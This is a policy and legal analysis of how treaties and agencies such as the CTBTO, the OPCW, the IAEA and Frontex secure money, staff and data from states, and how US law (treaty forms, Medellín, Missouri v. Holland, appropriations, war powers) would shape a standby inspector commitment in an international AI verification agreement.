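The test ban treaty has no clause on provisional application. Its signatories instead set up the Preparatory Commission by a separate resolution in November 1996. The Commission's tasks include the "provisional operation" of the monitoring network and the data centre, according to the CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025). Provisional operation lets the CTBTO run the equipment before the treaty enters into force, but it does not bring the treaty's obligations into effect, so nobody can demand an on-site inspection yet.

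Some hosts have accepted legal obligations in separate facility agreements with the CTBTO. The agreements regulate maintenance and upgrades and exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties. By the end of 2025, 50 of the 89 hosts had signed one, and 42 agreements were in force. Many of the 47 hosts without an agreement in force nonetheless have working stations.

In 2019, after an explosion at a military test site in northern Russia released radiation, several Russian stations that measure radioactivity stopped sending data to the CTBTO. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending it was voluntary. The stations later resumed, but the CTBTO had no way to force them to. The interruption was obvious to the other signatories because the stations normally send data continuously. It would be harder to detect a state quietly letting its roster of AI inspectors shrink.

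The CTBTO pays for most of the network from its members' dues. The main exception is the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, whose hosts pay for operation and maintenance, sometimes with help from donors, while the CTBTO pays to transmit and authenticate the data. In 2024 these stations supplied 84.1% of the data expected of them, compared with 87.8% for the primary seismic stations. Host funding may explain some of this difference, but the difference is small, and the centrally funded underwater stations supplied a similar share, 84.5%.

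The network has detected all of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO (2026). But in April 2026 the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said more work was needed to build international confidence that any test would be detected, the Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reported. The network has taken thirty years to reach its present size. The organisation's budgets from 1997 to 2025 totalled the equivalent of about $3.1 billion, of which around 80% went to verification.

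States may host these stations willingly because the stations reveal little about them. A seismic station in Australia mostly records events in other countries, whereas an AI body's power meters and chip registers would reveal what the host's own companies were doing. Hosts also receive something in return from the CTBTO, which trains their scientists, supplies data for tsunami warnings, and concluded warning agreements with Cuba and Peru in 2025. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) finds a similar exchange in the nuclear and chemical agencies, which support peaceful uses of the technology they police. It suggests that an AI agreement could attract members by sharing safe applications of AI.

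### Three ways to promise help against chemical weapons

Article X(7) of the Chemical Weapons Convention is a standby commitment that applies to every party. Each of the 193 parties undertakes to provide assistance through the OPCW, the organisation that administers the convention, and must choose at least one way of doing so:

- pay into a voluntary fund
- conclude an agreement with the OPCW to supply assistance on demand, if possible within 180 days of joining
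- declare, within 180 days of joining, what assistance it might provide if the OPCW appeals for it.

Assistance here means protection, such as gas detectors, protective clothing, decontamination equipment and medical treatment. A state that can no longer provide what it declared is still obliged to help.

A party requests assistance by telling the OPCW that someone has used chemical weapons against it or is threatening to. The director-general passes the request on to states that have offered help and opens an investigation within 24 hours. The investigators should normally report within 72 hours. The OPCW's Executive Council then has 24 hours to meet and another 24 to decide whether to send further assistance. It decides by simple majority, so no single state can veto the decision. In urgent cases the director-general can act earlier. This timetable would be almost fast enough for the example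 clause on AI.

The weakness is in how little states have promised. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article X of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026) reports that only 82 of the 193 parties had ever chosen one of the three options by the end of 2025, though the convention has been in force since 1997.

Of the states that did choose, 48 paid into the fund, 49 declared what they might provide, and some did both. Only Iran and Peru have signed agreements to supply assistance on demand, the option closest to a real standby commitment. The states that paid have contributed a total of €1,237,135, and interest has brought the fund to about €1.68 million. The Netherlands gave the most, €234,034. Bosnia and Herzegovina gave €1,500, which counts as a contribution because the convention sets no minimum.

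Declarations can also go out of date. The only offers the OPCW lists for the United States and Germany date from October 1997. South Africa's offer expired in 2005, and the country did not make another until 2022. The OPCW recently changed its database to allow it to archive offers that are no longer valid, and it urges governments to review theirs.

States have complied little better with a reporting duty in the same article. Every party must tell the OPCW each year about its programmes for protection against chemical weapons. In 2025, 69 of the 193 parties did so, and 17 of those reported that they had no programme or measures. The OPCW has repeatedly reminded governments of the deadline, with limited effect. Under the example clause on AI, reports would be due every 90 days, so the clause would need a stronger response to missed reports than a reminder.

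Countries in danger have still received help under the convention. In 2025 the OPCW trained 136 Ukrainian experts in seven courses and delivered seven chemical detectors to Ukraine. But that support relied on governments choosing to contribute to another trust fund, so it is better evidence for voluntary help than for Article X(7).

An AI treaty that offered the same three options would probably get the same result. Most governments would make a vague declaration or a token payment, and few would promise inspectors on demand. If drafters want to let a state pay instead of sending people, they should set the payment at what the people would cost, so that paying isn't an easy way to avoid the obligation. At the bottom of the salary range that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for senior AI engineers, twenty inspectors would cost $10 million a year, before travel and equipment.

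### The register for nuclear accidents

In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, states adopted a convention on assistance in a nuclear accident or radiological emergency. A party that needs help can ask any other party for it, directly or through the IAEA. The other party must promptly decide whether it can help and on what terms, and tell the requesting party, but it may refuse.

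The convention also requires parties to tell the IAEA, within the limits of their capabilities, which experts, equipment and materials they could make available. The IAEA keeps this information in a register called the Response and Assistance Network, which covers teams that can travel to an accident and specialists who can help from home, for example by analysing samples or estimating radiation doses. By the early 2020s, between 30 and 40 of the convention's more than 120 parties had registered. Some of the others may have no suitable teams, but the low figure shows that a duty achieves little when each state judges its own capabilities.

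The state that asks for help directs the work on its own territory and pays for the help unless the helper offers it free. Under the convention's standard terms, it also protects helpers from lawsuits there, although parties can opt out of the liability rules. An AI agreement would need similar protection, because few governments would lend inspectors if a company could sue them for a leaked model or a damaged cluster.

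The convention has worked in small emergencies. In December 2001 three men in a forest in Georgia found two hot metal objects, which were radioactive sources from abandoned Soviet generators, and used them for warmth. Georgia asked the IAEA for assistance, foreign specialists helped recover the sources, and hospitals in France and Russia treated two of the men. The assisting states had to spare only a few specialists and hospital beds, so the case does not show what governments would do if they needed the same experts at home.

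A state struck by a nuclear accident also wants helpers to come, whereas a state under suspicion in an AI inspection probably would not want inspectors. Governments that sent inspectors might face retaliation, so they would have more reason to refuse than they have had after accidents, and their freedom to refuse would matter more.

The register's division between travelling teams and help from home would suit AI well. A country could contribute analysts who examined power data or checked records in its own laboratories, which would be cheaper than keeping people ready to travel within 72 hours. Remote work would be possible only with material that could leave the inspected country, so people would still have to examine a company's code and training data on site.

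### Quotas for EU border guards

The strictest of these duties is in EU law. Frontex, the EU's border agency, used to depend on guards and equipment that countries volunteered. In 2018 the European Commission concluded that this had left "persistent gaps" in joint operations, as EUbusiness reported. A 2019 EU regulation created a standing corps of 10,000 officers. EU regulations bind member states without further ratification, because the states gave the EU the power to make them when they ratified its founding treaties. The Commission had wanted the full 10,000 by 2020, but the governments and the European Parliament settled on 2027.

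By then, the corps is to have 3,000 Frontex employees, 1,500 officers whom governments second for two years at a time, and 5,500 whom they lend for up to four months a year. Annexes to the regulation divide the seconded and lent officers among the participating countries. Of the 1,500 seconded officers, Germany must supply 225, France 170, Italy 125 and Malta 6. The regulation also provided for a temporary rapid reserve while the corps grew. *Frontex takes command* (2026) describes how officers from several countries went to Greece in 2020, after Turkey's president had encouraged thousands of refugees to cross the border.

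Normally a country under pressure asks for help, and Frontex agrees an operational plan with it. Each year Frontex and the governments negotiate which officers will serve where, but the regulation has already fixed the totals. A government may hold back officers it owes for short-term duty if it faces "an exceptional situation substantially affecting the discharge of national tasks", but it must give its reasons in writing. This exception is broader than the grounds for refusal in the example clause on AI, which are limited to attacks and natural disasters, though it does not cover ordinary inconvenience.

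The EU budget covers most deployment costs and gives governments money to recruit and train replacements for the officers they lend. If a government fails to meet its quota, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. No global agency has a comparable way to enforce a government's promise to supply staff.

Even so, the corps has grown more slowly than planned. The regulation scheduled 8,000 officers for 2025 and 9,000 for 2026. According to Commission figures in *Frontex to expand with new regulation* (2025), the corps had 6,757 at the end of March 2025, and *Frontex takes command* puts the number at around 7,000 at the beginning of 2026. These totals do not separate Frontex's own recruits from national contributions, so governments may not be responsible for the whole shortfall.

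The Commission has since referred to 7,000 existing officers seconded from member states. That number equals the sum of the national quotas for 2027, and together with Frontex's almost 3,000 employees it would make the corps nearly complete. The 7,000 figure is probably the number of officers governments will owe rather than the number now serving.

More staff also need competent management. In 2021 the European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, found that Frontex had not been effective enough in helping countries manage their borders, and doubted that it could handle its new role. The auditors also criticised the EU for deciding to expand Frontex without assessing the likely effects. A follow-up three years later found that Frontex had not carried out some of the auditors' recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU border control*.

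On 27 October 2026 the Commission proposed to triple the corps to 30,000. It would have 6,000 Frontex employees, 7,000 seconded officers and a new reserve of 17,000. Frontex would train the reserve officers, who would keep their normal jobs in national services until it needed them. HuffPost Greece's *Frontex «σε αναβολικά»* points out that 24,000 of the 30,000 would so come from national services. Deutschlandfunk's *EU will Frontex neu ausrichten* (2026) reports that the corps would not reach full size until 2041.

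The proposal would also create a quick reaction force that could deploy within 24 hours. Frontex's executive director could send it when a country in an emergency asked for help, according to the Commission's press release, reproduced in Europalov's *(Forslag) Europaparlaments- og rådsforordning (EU) .../... om Den europeiske grense- og kystvakt* (2026). Governments would have to report events that could seriously affect the EU's borders within 24 hours.

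The Parliament and the governments have yet to agree to any of this. The Commissioner for Internal Affairs, Magnus Brunner, said that member states had requested the expansion. But a note from the presidency of the Council of the EU, *The future of Frontex* (2025), records that member states generally wanted to discuss the agency's mandate and tasks before its size. The Commission wants €11.8 billion for Frontex for 2028 to 2034, about twice the current amount, while Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, wants to cap it at €8.9 billion, according to CILIP's *Frontex soll mehr Personal und neue Befugnisse erhalten* (2026).

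Some of the corps's design would work outside the EU. A reserve whose members keep their normal jobs would suit AI inspectors, who would lose touch with the technology if they spent years waiting to be deployed. However, many inspectors would have to come from AI companies and might work for a competitor of the company they inspect, a conflict of interest that border guards do not have. The agreement would have to bar inspectors from examining their employer or its rivals, which could leave few people eligible to inspect the largest sites.

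### Dues and an agency's own staff

An international agency with enough money can hire staff instead of asking states to lend them. Most large organisations collect assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of a budget that the members approve. The shares usually follow the UN's scale, which is based mainly on national income. Governments can pay contributions more easily than they can lend staff, because every state has a finance ministry but few have AI inspectors. Compliance is also easier to check, because the agency only has to confirm that the payment arrived.

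The *Certain Expenses* opinion confirmed that the UN can charge its members for operations some of them oppose, although the CTBTO and the OPCW rely on their own founding documents for that authority. The CTBTO's budget for 2025 was equivalent to $139.3 million. By the end of that year, it had collected about 84% of the dues, leaving roughly $22 million unpaid, and only 104 of the 187 signatories had paid in full. The collection rate was down from around 95% of the dollar portion and 93% of the euro portion in 2024.

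The number of states that pay in full is a poor guide to the money an agency receives, because a few rich countries provide most of it. That protects the budget against many small defaulters but exposes it to a single large one. An AI body would have the same problem if the United States and China paid most of its costs. Either could disrupt inspections by paying late, without formally refusing anything. A state that falls far enough behind may lose its vote, but the agency could still be left without the money to pay its inspectors.

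Governments also control an agency through the size of its budget. The CTBTO's members froze its budget for 2026 and 2027 in nominal terms, so inflation will reduce what it can buy. They agreed to let it keep $12.4 million of its $26.1 million surplus from 2022 and 2023, including $9.9 million to help maintain and replace ageing equipment. A network of AI sensors would need replacing more often, so an agency could easily end up with outdated equipment even if every member paid on time. Drafters could reduce that risk by giving the agency a separate equipment fund from the start.

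Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments have been much readier to pay for a permanent inspectorate than to promise help of their own. The OPCW employs its own inspectors and had conducted 3,518 chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025. Two states have agreed to supply assistance on demand. Inspection and assistance are different tasks, however, and the OPCW did not need outside assistance for most inspections.

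The convention also requires a state with chemical weapons to pay for destroying them and, unless the OPCW's council decides otherwise, for the inspectors who verify the destruction. An AI treaty could charge countries in proportion to their large chip clusters, and those countries could pass the cost on to the companies. This seems fairer than charging every country by national income, since most have no large clusters to inspect. But it would make the agency more dependent on the countries it watched most closely.

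Hiring enough people would be affordable. A hundred inspectors at $500,000 a year each would cost $50 million in salaries, a little over a third of the CTBTO's budget. Keeping them may be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that the OPCW generally limits staff to seven years, which already causes it to lose experience. Some turnover would help an AI agency keep up with new hardware, but a fixed limit would force out people who would be very hard to replace.

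An agency would still depend on states for some capacity, however large its budget. It cannot buy the legal power to stop exports, and governments are unlikely to sell it their best intelligence. It would also need states to supply extra inspectors in a crisis too large for its own staff.

### What an AI agreement could use

| Duty | What states owe | Who triggers it | Discretion left | Who pays | Record |
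|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban network | Sites for listed stations and laboratories | Nobody; data flow continuously | Considerable, while the treaty is not in force | CTBTO dues; hosts run auxiliary seismic stations | 307 of 337 facilities certified by the end of 2025 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article X(7) | Money, an agreement to supply help, or a declaration | A threatened party; OPCW council for further help | Wide choice of form and amount | Contributors and the voluntary fund | 82 of 193 parties have ever chosen an option |
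| Nuclear accident convention | A prompt answer and a notice of available capacity | The party that needs help | May refuse | Requesting state, unless help is free | 30 to 40 countries on the register in the early 2020s |
| EU border guard regulation | A fixed number of officers | Frontex, usually after a country's request | Narrow exception for exceptional situations | Mostly the EU budget | About 7,000 officers in early 2026; target for the year 9,000 |
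| Compulsory dues (CTBTO) | A share of the annual budget | Approval of the budget | None over the share; states can pay late | All signatories | About 84% collected in 2025 |

States appear to supply more when their duty specifies an amount. The EU told each government how many border officers it owed, and it now has most of the corps it planned. The Chemical Weapons Convention let each party choose its amount, and most gave nothing. The comparison is not entirely fair, because EU countries share a court, a budget and an open border that gives them a direct interest in one another's guards. States in a global AI agreement would have far less in common. Allies with similar export laws might agree on binding quotas sooner than the whole world could.

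Quotas would also improve the example clause, which requires twenty inspectors from every state regardless of size. If thirty states divided 600 inspectors in the EU's proportions, a country with Germany's share would owe 90 and one with Malta's share two or three. Population and border staff are poor measures of AI expertise, so a better formula might combine national income with the number of large data centres. It would need regular revision because chips move between countries faster than people do. A schedule like the EU's, with targets that rise each year, would give governments time to recruit.

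Judging by the test-ban network, the treaty should separate routine data from emergency help. States should send reports on chips and electricity continuously, or at least on fixed dates, without a vote each time. The agency would then notice a missing report at once, as the test-ban signatories did with the Russian stations. An annex could list the largest data centres and the sensors each must have, and the parties could update it without ratifying the whole treaty again.

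Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and have an unusual pattern of computing automatically trigger a formal challenge inspection. They argue that states rarely request one when the suspect has a powerful ally. None of the duties in the table works this way. An automatic trigger would remove the need to accuse anyone and save the time that a vote takes. It would also produce false alarms, because much permitted computing resembles a forbidden training run. A sensible version might automatically require the host to explain the pattern within a day and send inspectors only if the explanation was inadequate.

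Inspectors are most likely to arrive in time if the agency employs a core team, paid from dues, and calls on national reserves only when it needs more people. The core team could start work while governments released their reserves. Its members would also know enough to judge whether the reserves were properly trained, which the OPCW's list of old declarations cannot show.

Drafters could also use provisional application to put parts of the agreement into effect at different times. Governments could begin reporting on chips and power when they signed, if their existing laws let them collect the data. The duty to send inspectors could take effect at ratification, because parliaments would have to approve the money and staff.

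## How the United States can bind itself

The United States can accept an international duty in three ways. Two-thirds of the Senate can approve a treaty, both houses of Congress can approve an agreement by majority vote, or the President can make an agreement alone. All three can bind the country under international law, but they give the President very different powers at home. This matters for AI because American companies own most of the chips and logs an inspector would want to see, and a President needs a law to make them hand anything over. The United States would therefore need an Act of Congress to carry out the whole example clause, whichever form it chose.

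### Three forms of consent

Under Article II of the Constitution, the President makes treaties with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. If all 100 vote, 34 can defeat a treaty. The President alone negotiates, and FindLaw's *Treaty Power Under the Constitution* describes the Senate's role today as essentially legislative. The Senate can still attach conditions, and the President must accept them or give up the treaty. In arms control, the Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988 and the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 in 1997, but rejected the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, when only 48 senators voted for it.

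The second form is a congressional-executive agreement, which needs a majority in each house. Opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes to end debate, but that is still fewer than the 67 a treaty can require. The United States joined the World Health Organization this way in 1948, and Congress approved the first US-Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles by joint resolution in 1972. A 1961 arms control statute allows either form for agreements that limit American armaments.

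Some lawyers dispute that the two forms are interchangeable. In the 1990s Laurence Tribe of Harvard argued that the Constitution reserves major agreements for the Senate's two-thirds vote. Congress and successive presidents have not accepted this in trade policy. In 2001 a federal appeals court declined to rule on a challenge to the North American Free Trade Agreement because it considered the question political. Security commitments have more often gone to the Senate as treaties, so many senators would probably resist an AI agreement that avoided the two-thirds vote.

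Involving both houses would help with the example clause because a single Act could approve the agreement, require companies to report on their chips and authorise the money. A treaty would only approve the agreement, and the House would have to vote on the reporting requirement and the money later.

A President who makes an agreement alone must rely on powers that the Constitution or existing statutes give the office. The executive branch has often defined those powers broadly. Fisher (2006), in *The "Sole Organ" Doctrine*, traces an argument it often uses to an 1800 speech by John Marshall, then a congressman, who called the President "the sole organ of the nation in its external relations". Marshall was defending President Adams for carrying out an extradition treaty, but later presidents have used his words to claim much broader power.

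Existing statutes would still let the United States carry out part of such an agreement. Federal agencies can already lend employees for up to five years to international organisations in which the United States participates. A President could therefore send government AI experts to an international body that the country had joined, and could also share records that agencies already hold. Existing statutes can sometimes be used to impose duties on companies too. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which shows how little an international body could rely on reports that depend on one President's policy.

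| Form | Approval needed | What it could support in the example clause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | The whole clause as an international duty | Money and most duties on companies need a further Act |
| Agreement approved by both houses | A majority in each, and usually 60 senators to end debate | The whole clause, with company reports and funding authority in the same Act | Senators may insist on a treaty |
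| Agreement by the President alone | None | Loans of federal staff and sharing of existing records | No new duties on companies and no new money |

The third form would suit the notification system for AI incidents that the United States and China discussed in 2026. That system would need little or no new law.

### The UN Participation Act

Congress has written a standby commitment into American law once before. It passed the *United Nations Participation Act of 1945* five months after the Senate approved the UN Charter, and section 6 covers the forces envisaged in Article 43 of the Charter. The section authorises the President to negotiate special agreements with the Security Council, but Congress must approve each one by Act or joint resolution. After that, the President needs no further authorisation from Congress to supply the agreed forces, facilities or assistance when the Council calls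 for them under Article 42. Section 6 does not authorise the President to supply anything beyond the agreed amount.

Section 6 is untested because the United States has never concluded a special agreement, but it is still the best American model for an AI standby commitment. Under it, Congress decides in advance how much the country must supply, and the President can then answer a call within hours. A similar Act for AI could approve twenty inspectors and a testing cluster once, instead of before every inspection. Section 6 itself would need amending to do this, because its permission covers only calls under Article 42, which would come too late for monitoring.

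When the Council calls on the United States to apply measures under Article 41, section 5 lets the President investigate, regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications between foreign countries or their nationals and anyone under American jurisdiction. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order faces a fine of up to $1 million, up to 20 years in prison, or both. If the Council ordered states to stop selling AI chips to a violator, the President could use section 5 without going back to Congress. The power to investigate might also extend to Nvidia's foreign sales. But the section would not cover a training run that an American company carried out in the United States for its own use, and it does not mention lending staff.

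It would also be useless to an AI body outside the UN, since only the Security Council can trigger it. This matters less for export cut-offs, because the President can already restrict chip exports under ordinary export control law, as recent administrations have done. A treaty could require the President to use that power, and the President would not need a new statute to comply.

Section 7, which Congress added in 1949, comes closest to lending inspectors. If the UN asks for help, the President may detail up to 1,000 members of the armed forces at a time as observers, guards or other non-combatants. The Defense Department may also provide facilities and lend equipment. Twenty inspectors and a secure computing cluster would fit easily within these limits, but the conditions are awkward:

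- the UN activity must be specifically directed to the peaceful settlement of disputes, and may not involve the use of armed forces under Chapter VII
- the people must belong to the armed forces, while most experts on large training runs are civilians
- the President must find that helping is consistent with the national interest
- nothing in the Act permits anyone to disclose information that another law protects.

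The third condition makes section 7 a poor basis for a binding promise. Section 7 lets the President approve a request, but an agreement requiring approval every time would conflict with the President's duty to judge each request against the national interest. Under the fourth condition, inspectors might be unable to share what they knew about American chips if export control or secrecy laws protected that information.

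Elsewhere, the Act usually requires the President to notify four congressional committees at least 15 days before giving peacekeeping assistance worth $3 million or more to the UN, or $14 million or more if the UN is to repay it. If Congress copied that rule into an AI statute, the United States would miss the example clause's 72-hour deadline by twelve days. Congress could instead require notice within a day or two of the call, which would keep legislators informed without delaying the inspectors.

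### Medellín and the limits of a binding duty

A treaty can bind the United States without becoming law that its own courts will apply. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had failed to inform 51 Mexican prisoners of their right to contact their consulate. It ruled that the country had to review their convictions and sentences, by means of its own choosing. One of the prisoners, José Medellín, was on death row in Texas. President George W. Bush announced that state courts would give effect to the ruling, but the highest criminal court in Texas refused to reopen the case.

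In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled for Texas because the treaties behind an ICJ judgment were not self-executing, meaning that they did not take effect as domestic law without a statute. Nobody disputed that the judgment bound the United States internationally. The court relied mainly on Article 94 of the UN Charter, under which each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. It read this wording as a promise that governments would act in future, and noted that the article does not state that they "shall" or "must" comply. The Charter's only remedy for noncompliance is referral to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The court reasoned that if American courts had to enforce ICJ judgments automatically, the United States could no longer use its veto to block enforcement.

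The court also held that the President could not alone turn a treaty that is not self-executing into domestic law. That responsibility belongs to Congress, and a President who acts without it goes against the understanding on which the Senate gave its consent. The government had cited earlier cases in which presidents settled financial claims against foreign countries by executive agreement. The court replied that those cases rested on 200 years of practice that Congress had accepted and covered a narrow set of circumstances. According to the Death Penalty Information Center's *International Law Experts Question Supreme Court Decision in Medellin Case*, Texas executed Medellín in August 2008. The execution left the United States in breach of its duty to Mexico.

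Justice Breyer, writing for the three dissenters, thought it a mistake to look for explicit wording, because treaties often have many parties with different rules about domestic effect. In Britain, for example, treaties almost always need legislation, so a clause making them directly enforceable would make little sense there. He also warned that about 70 other treaties contained similar promises to submit disputes to the ICJ. This is a fair criticism of how the majority read old treaties, but it matters less for new ones because drafters now know what American judges will look for.

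Article 43 of the Charter has the same weakness as Article 94, because it also says that members "undertake" to make forces available. An AI agreement should say that states "shall" supply capacity, but that word would not be enough by itself. The court wanted terms showing that the President and the Senate meant the treaty to have domestic effect, though it did not require specific wording. Drafters could add a sentence applying the reporting duties directly to companies. But lawyers generally accept that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or appropriate money without an Act of Congress, so a company that ignored the reporting duty might still face no penalty.

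The decision affects the parts of the example clause differently. The court left the President free to carry out treaty duties by other lawful means, so the government could send federal employees to inspect a foreign data centre without a new law, provided it had the staff and money. Reporting every 90 days would be harder, because if Nvidia or a data-centre operator refused to supply figures, officials would need a statute to compel them.

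Congress can solve this in advance. The court cited a statute on investment disputes that requires American courts to enforce the financial awards of certain international tribunals as if they were final judgments of a state court. An AI statute could similarly require companies to report to a federal agency on fixed dates, and direct that agency to pass the reports to the international body without deciding each time whether to do so.

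The best time to pass such a statute is before the President ratifies the agreement. Verdict's *The Supreme Court Ducks a Treaty Power Question but Raises Broader Questions* (2014) explains that the Chemical Weapons Convention is not self-executing, so Congress had to pass an implementing Act. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Act until October 1998, and the government submitted its first declarations on the chemical industry only in 2000. The country thus missed a deadline that it had pressed others to accept. With a similar delay, an AI agreement would have no American chip register for its first three years.

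Congress can repeal or override even a good statute. American courts also apply a later federal statute over an earlier treaty if the two conflict. Congress used that power in 1971, when it allowed imports of chromium from Southern Rhodesia although the Security Council had ordered an embargo and the United States had voted for it. A federal appeals court held the following year that Congress had the power to do this. The United States openly violated a binding UN decision for about five years, legally under its own law, before Congress reversed itself in 1977. Section 5 of the UN Participation Act still contains the rules Congress then adopted on certificates of origin for steel containing chromium.

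### How far a treaty can extend federal power

The federal government has only the powers the Constitution gives it, and the states keep the rest. A treaty can extend those powers by letting Congress legislate on matters otherwise left to the states. Early in the twentieth century, Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and lower courts struck it down because they thought wild game was a matter for the states. In 1916 the United States concluded a treaty with Britain to protect birds that migrate between the United States and Canada, and Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing the new law. Its lawyers warned that if treaties could reach matters reserved to the states, the President and the Senate could control state elections or hand a state to a foreign power.

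The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). It held that the treaty was valid, that Congress could pass whatever law was necessary and proper to carry it out, and that the treaty power is not limited to what Congress could do without a treaty. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Missouri v. Holland (1920)* notes that the Constitution doesn't list the subjects treaties may cover, although the word "treaty" may imply some limits, such as the need for a real agreement with another country. Some have suggested that a treaty must also concern a matter of international interest. AI training would meet that test if foreign governments feared the results enough to sign a treaty about it.

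A treaty cannot override constitutional rights. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled for two American women whom courts-martial had tried without a jury for killing their husbands, servicemen stationed in Britain and Japan. The government had argued that agreements with the two host countries justified the trials. Four justices said that no agreement with a foreign nation can free any branch of government from the restraints of the Constitution. Two more agreed with the result only because these were capital cases, so the broad statement lacked a majority, but courts and governments have nonetheless treated it as settled law. An AI agreement could therefore give the federal government new subjects to regulate but could not take away a company's protection against unreasonable searches.

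The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Missouri v. Holland* in 2014. Carol Anne Bond, of Pennsylvania, had spread toxic chemicals where her husband's lover would touch them, causing the woman a minor burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. She argued that such an assault was a matter for the state. Before the decision, the American Society of International Law (2013) had pointed out what was at stake, because under *Holland*, if a treaty is valid, the statute that carries it out is valid too.

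In *Bond v. United States*, the court overturned Bond's conviction without deciding that point. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), it held that Congress would have needed to be much clearer to reach so far into an area that normally belongs to the states. Swaine, in *Bond's breaches*, says the case illustrates a new maxim, "hard cases make no law at all". According to *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, three justices, Thomas, Scalia and Alito, would have had courts enforce limits on the treaty power, but only Scalia and Thomas would also have limited Congress's power to implement a valid treaty. *Missouri v. Holland* thus remains good law, though a later court could narrow it.

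That would probably matter little for AI. Congress can regulate interstate and foreign commerce, and companies buy advanced chips and sell computing services across state and national borders on a vast scale. The government did not rely on its commerce power in *Bond*, so the decision does not prevent Congress from using that power here. Congress could almost certainly require a chip register and control large training runs even without a treaty.

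The decision is more useful as a warning about vague drafting. If an AI statute only ordered companies to give the international body "all necessary assistance", judges might read it narrowly, especially where it touched property or local crime. Congress should instead specify the size of the clusters the statute covers, the records companies must keep and who may see them. It should also place these duties on companies and federal agencies. State utility regulators hold much information about electricity, but since 1997 the Supreme Court has barred the federal government from ordering state officials to run its programmes. The Court has not said that a treaty would change this.

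### Money

The Constitution allows the Treasury to pay out money only under an appropriation made by law, and no international agreement can replace one. Even an Act that authorises spending does not normally provide the funds. Section 8 of the UN Participation Act authorises "such sums as may be necessary" for the American share of UN expenses, but Congress still has to appropriate them.

Congress has often paid less than the UN asked for. In 1994 it capped the American share of peacekeeping costs at 25%, starting the next year, although the UN was charging more. By the end of the decade the United States owed over $1 billion by the UN's count. The Participation Act also forbids the State Department to pay more than 22% of the UN's regular budget. In 2000, after years of American pressure, the other members agreed to lower the maximum share from 25% to 22%. Congress accepted that the United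 States had a duty to pay but disputed the amount, and an AI body could expect similar disputes.

Twenty inspectors would cost little by comparison, even at $500,000 each. However, the normal federal civil service pay scale stops just below $200,000, so Congress would have to permit higher salaries.

Keeping the inspectors ready all year may be harder than finding the money. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, and if it fails to agree on a budget, they must suspend much of their work, as they did for 43 days in the autumn of 2025. During such a gap, staff might need special permission to travel, and inspectors who stopped training would be out of date when next called. Congress could avoid this by giving the inspectorate money that remains available for several years. A reserve of $30 million would pay the twenty inspectors for three years at that rate.

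### Approval in advance

If the example clause covered only civilian inspectors, Congress could approve sending them in advance without much constitutional difficulty. The government already sends civil servants abroad under general laws, and an inspection is not an act of war. It is less certain that Congress could approve in advance if an AI agreement also promised armed forces, for example to protect inspectors in a conflict zone or destroy an illegal data centre.

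Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, nobody may infer authority to send American forces into hostilities from a treaty, past or future, unless Congress has passed legislation that specifically authorises it. That legislation must also state that it is meant to count as authorisation under the resolution. Senate consent to an AI treaty would therefore not be enough, however clearly the treaty promised troops. Presidents have disputed parts of the resolution as limits on their constitutional powers, but a government planning a standby commitment would be unwise to rely on that argument.

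A statute approving a special agreement could easily include the required words. The more fundamental dispute is whether Congress may approve a deployment before it knows who the enemy is. The Senate debated this in December 1945, when Burton Wheeler of Montana proposed amending the UN Participation Act to require Congress to authorise each use of American forces by the Security Council. The Senate rejected the amendment 65 to 9.

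Supporters of advance approval can point to that vote and to Congress's long practice of granting authority conditionally. In 1795 Congress let the President call out the militia in case of invasion, and in 1827 the Supreme Court held that the President alone decides whether such an emergency exists. A 1957 resolution on the Middle East declared the country prepared to use armed forces to defend states there against communist aggression if the President found it necessary. In *Medellín* the Supreme Court repeated the accepted view that the President's authority is greatest when Congress has authorised the action. Supporters add that a force that must wait for a new vote is not really on standby, and that other countries will not rely on it.

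Opponents reply that the power to declare war belongs to Congress because the decision depends on circumstances. A legislator who agrees in 2027 to provide a battalion cannot judge the dangers of using it against a nuclear power in 2035. The President also directs the American vote in the Security Council, so a President with advance approval could vote for an operation and then join it without asking Congress about either. *Medellín* does not fully answer this objection, because the authority it describes includes only what Congress can delegate, and the dispute is over whether Congress can delegate the decision to go to war in advance.

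The opponents' best evidence comes from experience since 2001. A week after the September attacks, President Bush signed a resolution authorising force against those responsible. His successors relied on it for two decades, including against Islamic State, which did not exist under that name in 2001. Such approval is hard to withdraw because a President who wants to keep the authority can veto a repeal. Congress then needs two-thirds of both houses to override the veto, although a simple majority was enough to grant the authority.

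President Truman avoided the question in 1950, when he sent troops to Korea after the Security Council had recommended help for the South. Congress had no special agreement to approve, and he did not ask it to authorise the war. His supporters cited his power as commander-in-chief and the Council's resolutions. Critics thought he had bypassed the one procedure Congress had created for supplying forces to the UN. His action may show what presidents can do without being stopped, but it is a weak precedent for a standing commitment because nobody had promised those troops in advance.

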